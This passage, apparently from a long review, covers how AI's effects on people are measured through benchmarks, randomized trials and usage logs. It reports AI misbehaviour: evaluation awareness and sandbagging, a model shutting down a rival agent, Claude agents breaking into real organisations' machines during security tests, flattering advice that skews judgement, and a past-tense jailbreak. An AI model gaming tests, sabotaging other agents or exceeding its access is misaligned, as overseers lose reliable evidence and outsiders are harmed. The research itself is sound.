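Part of that gap probably comes from how the study found its sources. The researchers looked for third-party work by searching for evaluations of each dimension, so they were unlikely to find sources that didn't cover it. They included developers' reports whether or not they covered the dimension, and those reports received many zeros. The comparison is good evidence that outsiders report in detail on the things they choose to study, but weaker evidence that they are three times as thorough as developers in general.

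The trend among developers doesn't have this problem, because it compares like with like. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The average was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined, but more erratically. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release.

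Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One interviewee from a company said evaluations get done if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject on which companies prefer to report nothing. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets the most attention because it can embarrass a company and is easier to define.

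Some of the gaps are more excusable, because reliable methods for measuring privacy risks and labour conditions hardly exist, and several interviewees complained about the time and staff that new ones would take. These difficulties don't excuse developers' silence on environmental impact, which they were reporting a few years ago. Outsiders can't easily estimate that impact themselves, because they don't know how much computing power a company used or where its data centres are.

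The study scored how much detail the reports gave, not the quality of the evaluations. It also left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and employment, because these depend on how people use a model. So even a perfect score on all seven dimensions would reveal little about whether users are better off.

### ImpactBench, a test for human impact

The most ambitious attempt to get at human impact with a model test appeared in October 2026. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test whether models behave in ways that experts consider good or bad for the people who use them. The process has four steps:

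1. Experts propose behaviours to look for and supply evidence that they matter, and the researchers adapt others from existing benchmarks. A language model drafts these as metrics, which experts on the team review. The current set has 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as inviting users to think a decision through, and 349 describe harmful behaviour.
2. A language model writes three scenarios for each metric, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. In one example, a learner is choosing between a design course and a programming course.
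3. Another model plays the user for up to six turns and tries to bring out a failure. The learner presses for a straight recommendation, and at the third turn might mention that the enrolment deadline is close.
4. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. If the tested model merely compared the two courses, that would not count as inviting the learner to think.

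The researchers put ten models through every scenario, which produced 48,540 conversations. A model passes a helpful metric by showing the behaviour and a harmful one by avoiding it. The overall pass rates were 68.7% and 53.1%, with large differences between areas:

| Area | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
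| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The learning scores are very low. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the thesis and outline of a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. It later refused to invent citations, so it would have passed a test for fabricated sources.

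The simulated users push hard, so these rates don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Experts on the team rated a sample of the conversations and judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of them. The gap between 68.7% and 53.1% also doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder than helping, since the two figures come from different metrics.

The judge's verdicts matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases, but the sample was small. The 19 experts gave 297 ratings across 18 metrics, but only four metrics had four or five experts rating the same conversations. At nine conversations per metric, that makes 36 conversations, and 83.3% would be 30 of them. The experts also often disagreed with each other. On those four metrics, two experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, and agreement was lowest on whether a model had properly supported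 learning.

The experts also had doubts about some of the tests. In 33 assessments of whether the example conversations properly tested a metric, they answered yes 20 times, unsure ten times and no three times. All ten models had a pass rate of zero for harmful behaviour on one group of metrics, which covers whether models intrude on users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the scoring of that group before attributing the result to the models.

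The choice of judge is another weak point. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations and was also one of the ten models tested. It came second on both kinds of metric, just behind GPT-5.6 Terra, which belongs to the same model family. The ranking may be fair, but a judge biased toward its own family's style would produce the same result. Rescoring the conversations with another company's model would help show whether the judge was biased.

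ImpactBench measures how models behave, not what happens to users, because none of its 48,540 conversations includes a real person. The "student" is another copy of Claude Sonnet 5, so the conversations can't show whether a real student would learn any psychology. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure behavioural proxies, and that passing a metric on supporting users' independence doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent. Six turns are also too few to reveal dependence or loss of skill that builds up over months.

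The maths trial by Bastani and colleagues illustrates what this leaves out. ImpactBench would probably have correctly ranked the tutor that gave hints above the plain chatbot that gave answers, but it could not have shown how much worse the chatbot's users would do on the exam. It might also have given the hint tutor high marks for supporting learning, although that tutor brought no gain on the exam. Before using pass rates to forecast learning, researchers would need to show that the rates predict outcomes for real students.

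### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. It gives three reasons for the gap: many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they are named after, good benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might fail.

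For the second reason, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that made its chatbot friendlier and then reran its usual benchmarks could easily miss the increase in errors. An example of the third reason is that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to bypass a model's safety training.

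*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes consistent differences between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and the real tasks they can do reliably.

Better questions and larger samples could narrow much of this gap, but they help less if the model behaves differently because it is being tested.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In experiments, some models have also deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

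Test results can improve from one model to the next only because the newer model recognises more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of some kind, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 4% of them. If its successor is just as bad in real use but recognises 90% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 1%, which the developer would report as a fourfold improvement.

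*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that, in the past year, some of the most advanced systems have recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour in response. This makes good results hard to interpret. If a new model misbehaves less in simulated tasks than its predecessor, either it has improved or it has become better at spotting simulations, and test scores alone can't show which. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point to research in which some models misbehaved even though they knew they were in a test, as if playing a part.

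What a model says it would do may not match what it does. Suppose a model says that attacking a stranger's software would be harmful, but attacks it anyway when that helps to finish a task. A questionnaire would make this model look much safer than its conduct shows it to be. Any safety benchmark that asks models to judge a situation in words has this weakness.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

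Companies use pre-release tests to support claims about how dangerous their models are. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI acting against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to how models behaved in tests meant to bring out dangerous tendencies. In one test, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent working in the same environment.

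METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI, published a review of Anthropic's risk assessment on 20 October. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or the models' training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

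A model that repeatedly fails at a difficult task, even when evaluators try hard to help it succeed, probably can't do the task yet. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, particularly if the model can recognise a test. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited will also stop being valid as models improve. Anthropic will need better evidence about behaviour before that happens, and METR's review suggests that the company doesn't have it.

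METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have learned this. Such reviews can also lead to corrections. After an earlier review of a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk from AI that automates research, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the published text.

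### Why the tests are still worth running

Tests of models are quicker and easier to run than studies of people. Desai and colleagues collected their results with about 1,050 hours of computing, or about six weeks on one high-end chip. A trial in schools can take a term or more and needs the consent of teachers, parents and pupils. The developer may have replaced the model before the trial ends.

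Tests before release are also easy to repeat. An evaluator can run the same scenarios on ten models, or on every update of one model, and see what changed. Even a crude test for sycophancy would have given OpenAI something to weigh against the favourable user ratings for its GPT-4o update. Because of Goodhart's law, evaluators have to keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

Failed tests are usually more informative than passed ones. If a model writes a simulated student's essay, it can presumably write a real student's essay too, and its developer can fix that before any student uses it. When a possible harm is severe, there is a strong argument for testing before release, even with imperfect tests, because a developer that waited for evidence from real users would have to expose them to the harm first.

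However, the tests can themselves put people at risk. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during security evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine and viewed one person's private information. The model seems to have mistaken the machine for part of the exercise, and only 1% of its reasoning considered that the target might be an unrelated third party.

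## Experiments with people who use AI

Researchers give AI to some people and not to others, then compare how the two groups fare. The aim is to learn what happens to people who act on a model's output, which tests of the model alone don't measure.

Ideally, researchers would compare a person's outcome with AI, Y(1), to the outcome the same person would have had without it, Y(0), but they can observe only one of the two. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't can be misleading because the groups may already differ. For example, a pupil who turns to a chatbot may already have been struggling. If researchers randomly assign who gets AI, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that came before, including things the researchers did not record. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the average of Y(1) − Y(0). Chance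 can still leave the groups slightly different, and a confidence interval shows roughly how much this could affect the estimate.

Random assignment doesn't help researchers choose which outcome to measure. A flawless trial that records only practice scores will accurately estimate the effect on those scores, but not on other outcomes. The most useful trials for judging proxies measure both the proxy and something closer to what people care about.

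### Medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

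The convenient measure is how well a model does by itself. The researchers also ran a version of the experiment in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient using the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real person using the model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

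People who didn't use an AI model had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming medical conditions compared with people who did. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

In transcripts of conversations with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. When they didn't, it was often because the user had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. Users then failed to pick out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions on users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

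The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with the scores of people who used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while its users scored below 20%.

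Simulated patients, which resemble the simulated users in ImpactBench, weren't much better at predicting how real people would do. Real people were only slightly more likely to choose the right care in scenarios where the simulated patients did well, and there was no relationship between the two groups' success at naming conditions. The simulated patients' choices also varied far too little. Each combination of model and scenario was run ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never.

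The trial is strong evidence that users don't automatically benefit from a model's medical knowledge, but weaker evidence that chatbots make people's decisions worse. Choosing where to seek care probably matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the AI users did no worse at this than the other participants, although most people in every group chose wrongly. Nobody in the trial was ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them badly.

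### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Most experiments on programming had found that AI makes people faster, but their tasks or outcome measures were flawed. Peng and colleagues found a 56% speedup, but the programmers in their experiment wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. Studies of real work found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code or the number of submitted changes. AI can increase both without getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several.

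In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

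Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

The 19% figure also relies on self-reports, because the developers recorded their own working times. But recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. The developers were quite good at telling long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged the effect of AI, which they could not observe directly. A manager who asks staff how much time AI saves them is asking for the same kind of estimate.

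Counting lines of code would also have misled the manager. On tasks where AI was available, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour the work was forecast to take.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar code or better models, and the result soon looked out of date.

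### The shortage of people willing to work without AI

METR, where Becker and colleagues did their study, began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 (METR 2026). It included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took the original developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The original group's estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, although *Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of the evidence, describes the group's result as essentially unchanged.

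METR thinks the true gain is probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20.

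A study that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks where it helps, because the randomization covers only the tasks they submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would shorten five of them to four hours each and make no difference to the others, for an overall saving of 30%. If the developer keeps three of the first five out of the study, the remaining seven tasks show a saving of only 17%.

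One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others had an AI agent work on one task while they did something else, which makes "time spent" hard to define. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part.

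More recent figures come from records of software teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, as of May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. Nobody assigned AI at random, so something other than AI may have contributed. Still, the figures suggest that the time a developer spends on a task, which METR used as its outcome, is also a proxy, because it doesn't include the time of the colleague who checks the code or of whoever fixes it later.

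### Practice scores and exam scores

The maths trial by Bastani and colleagues took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to Dolan, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, with four 90-minute sessions. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils using the guarded tutor, which gave hints, solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI, yet did no better on the exam.

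A school that relied on practice scores would have picked the less harmful of the two chatbots. But it would also have expected pupils to learn far more with the guarded tutor than without AI, and they learned no more. Asking the pupils wouldn't have helped much, since even the high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

One trial in one school isn't enough to establish how AI affects learning, and later results vary. A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published in November 2026, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, only 52 of which gave strong evidence of cause and effect. In the latest round of screening, 201 of 868 new papers were randomised trials or close substitutes, and 32 met the reviewers' standard. Most of the collection is preprints, and a language model did the first screening, so the reviewers may have missed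 some good studies.

The review finds that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, though neither use reliably improves learning. In Barcaui's study of Brazilian undergraduates, AI helped students finish a presentation sooner, but they did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In a trial by Lu and colleagues, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback. Their students' revised work got higher marks, but the students did no better on a later test.

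Some results conflict with the idea that hints are better than answers. Cao and colleagues found that American college students learned more when they immediately got the correct answer and an explanation than when a chatbot withheld the answer and offered hints and encouragement. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may explain the difference. The guarded tutor in Turkey worked from material supplied by teachers, while the hints in the newer study came from the AI itself. This explanation is plausible but still a guess, because the two trials also differ in country, age group and subject.

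The effect of an AI tool may also depend on what students have to do with it. Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform for American middle schools. Only students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on improved on the material they had practised.

### Companionship and loneliness

Wellbeing is harder to measure than performance at work or school, where there is at least an agreed task. Companies also have plenty of data that could easily be mistaken for a measure of wellbeing, such as how long people use a product and whether they come back.

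*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, a 42% increase that an engagement metric would count as an improvement.

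ChatGPT's effect on loneliness is much less clear. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and may have talked for longer because they were becoming lonely. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but not for later events, such as a friend moving away.

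After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users were less lonely than text users by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, a tiny difference. But the type of chatbot had itself changed how long people talked, and adjusting for something that the treatment changed removes some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied the chatbot's personality. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted like a close friend. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

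After the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. AI companies usually collect ratings after single conversations, when the friendlier versions have the largest advantage. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder at the end of conversations and said they were more likely to seek out AI companionship.

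The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones. The confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. This result is weak evidence about rare cases or people in crisis. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder about leaving it. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a cold one.

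### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, in which users gave high ratings to advice that may have been bad for them. In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to take the user's side or to push back. The version that took the user's side endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

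On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. They also felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its effect on them.

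The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as support. Without a neutral comparison, part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been with no advice. It's also unclear whether apologising was always right, particularly in the live chats, where only one side of a real quarrel was present. The case that flattery distorted people's judgement is stronger for the imagined disputes, because crowds of online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong.

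These objections matter less when judging ratings as a proxy, because the same conversation moved satisfaction and willingness to make amends in opposite directions. A company that relied on the ratings would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with its GPT-4o update.

### Trials where the convenient measure was right

In several of these trials, AI could directly improve the misleading measure. A chatbot can supply practice answers, write extra lines of code or make someone feel understood without improving their learning, speed or judgement. In the medical trial, by contrast, the models' scores were misleading because they left out the user's part of the job, not because anyone had inflated them.

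In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' ratings of how helpful each conversation was agreed with the health results better than ratings of engagement did. People found the friendly and cold versions equally helpful, and the two had similar effects on health. They rated conversations about their emotions 4 points less helpful than conversations about politics, and people assigned to the emotional topics finished the month in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Two comparisons aren't enough to recommend helpfulness ratings in general, especially since users in the flattery experiments rated the worse adviser's quality higher.

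Enjoyment sometimes goes with learning. In a trial by Heldreth and colleagues, covered in the Stanford review, American high-school students preferred an interactive AI tool to a digital textbook and did better with it, both immediately and several days later. But in three other studies in the review, AI improved undergraduates' experience or lightened their workload without improving their learning. A school can therefore conclude little about learning from an enthusiastic survey unless the students' knowledge has also been tested.

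In other trials, AI simply helped. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, learning gains were 17% for those who received maths help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% for those who received no help. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a specially designed chatbot were less distressed a week later than a control group. The control group only filled in questionnaires, though, so a conversation with a friend or an hour of writing might have helped just as much.

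### What short trials with volunteers miss

Most of these experiments lasted from a single session to a few weeks. The Stanford review found studies in which learning gains were still present three days to a week later, but no evidence on whether they last longer. Four weeks may also be too short for a habit of confiding in a chatbot to affect someone's friendships.

Models change faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published the paper in February 2026. How much the delay matters depends on what limited people's results. In programming, the estimated effect of AI changed sign in less than a year. In education, the meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4, even though version 4 does better on reasoning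 benchmarks. In the medical scenarios, the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge would add little. A newer model might help more by asking better questions.

Participants are volunteers, often recruited online for a small payment, and they tend to do little more than the study asks. Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.32. Very few used it as heavily as the people doctors and parents worry about, and it would be hard to justify assigning anyone to use it that much.

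Trials that compare individuals can also miss spillovers. In a study also in the Stanford review, Sungu and colleagues gave an AI tool to secondary-school teachers in Turkey. Their pupils lost motivation and confidence, although nobody had told them that the teachers were using AI. A trial that recorded only the teachers' time would have missed this. Comparing individual writers would similarly miss a fall in variety across all the stories people write with AI. Researchers can catch some of these effects by assigning whole schools or firms to use AI or not, but that takes many more participants.

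Groups without AI are also getting harder to form. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers in the "no AI" condition could still use search engines, some of which now include AI. Researchers can instead compare versions of a product, as Kirk and colleagues did. This shows which version is better for people, but not whether they would be better off without any of them.

Researchers can still form an unexposed group for some products. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, and others to a control group without AI. About 72% of the people Fang and colleagues recruited had never used a companion chatbot, but 47% were already using ChatGPT at least a few times a week.

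## Usage records kept by AI companies

AI companies' usage records include logs of conversations and tasks, and users' thumbs-up ratings. They cover ordinary use, and far more people than any trial could recruit. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week.

Usage records contain medical worries, family quarrels and business secrets. There are too many conversations for people to read, and many users would object if company staff tried. Companies therefore have language models read the conversations and give researchers only counts and summaries.

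### How conversations become statistics

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Ordinary software records others, such as the number of turns.
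2. Another model turns each description of a task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into groups.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A language model looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
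5. Another check by a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with writing a dark comedy.

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a single person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

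The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations, which they generated in several languages so that they would already know the topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are probably messier because people change the subject or don't fully explain what they want. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final groups. An audit of that size could miss rare leaks, and Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

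The method is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. It can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single chat. Anthropic's safety staff run a version without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, which lets them trace results back to accounts. They found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but they all came from a coordinated spam operation, which Anthropic banned.

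### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic has used this approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, particularly for work. The company has had to keep changing what it measures. The September 2025 edition, *Anthropic Economic Index report*, added geography and use by businesses that build Claude into their own software. Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex tasks are, how much freedom Claude has and how often it succeeds.

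Success rates can greatly change the economic conclusions. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that allowing for checking, errors and rework cut an estimated gain in US-style labour productivity growth from 1.8% a year to between 1% and 1.2%. But the success rate is itself a proxy. Anthropic gets it by asking Claude about the transcripts, so Claude is in effect grading its own work without seeing whether the code ran or the client accepted the report.

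The next edition found that experienced users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers on the same tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* attributes this to people improving with practice. Practice may well help, but people who get poor results may also give up, so those who stay long enough to become experienced would tend to be the more successful ones.

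Anthropic's June 2026 edition sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier editions had each used a seven-day sample. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample that included the deadline would have greatly exaggerated how much people use Claude for tax, and a sample from any other week would have missed the surge.

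Use had also moved from chats to long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent, with little input from the user. When people produced a blog post in chat or in Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, the median conversation had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session had a single human prompt. Counting messages would make Claude Code users appear to use AI much less, though they had handed over more of the work. Anthropic therefore began recording what each conversation produced, such as an explanation, a document or an app.

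The logs did not record what users thought was happening to their jobs, so Anthropic surveyed them and linked their answers to their usage. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

Nearly 60% of respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects than people who worked through tasks with it, possibly because they were already more enthusiastic about AI. Anthropic found much the same pattern after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

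In all, 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated heavily were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments and that people's skills could still be eroding. Pupils in the maths trial by Bastani and colleagues, for example, learned less without noticing.

The respondents were not typical workers. About 30% had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women, and drivers, cooks and builders were under-represented. The survey also showed that inferring users' jobs from the logs of what they ask Claude to do will often give the wrong answer. Only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, far below the share of respondents who were managers.

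How often people use AI for a task may also be a poor guide to how much the task matters. In an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7%. But scientists in an accompanying survey said that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

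### What people do with ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed identifying details, and a language model sorted the messages into categories the researchers had written in advance. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own.

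Fixed categories make trends easier to follow than Clio's groups do, because those groups depend on the conversations in each sample. But fixed categories can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list. The sorting may also be unreliable. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers checked the sorting against human judgement on only 149 conversations, and the human judges often disagreed.

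The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%, for instance when they were expressing a feeling.

Programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude in an earlier Anthropic study. The ChatGPT figure includes messages unrelated to work, but even if every programming message was for work, programming would make up only about 16% of ChatGPT's work messages. The two companies' users therefore seem to differ, and neither group can represent AI users in general.

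Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the total. Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but that ranking was based on online posts and articles, which probably over-represent this use. Still, 1.9% of the 2.6 billion messages sent each day in June 2025 is about 50 million, so a use that makes up a small part of a company's traffic can still affect a lot of people.

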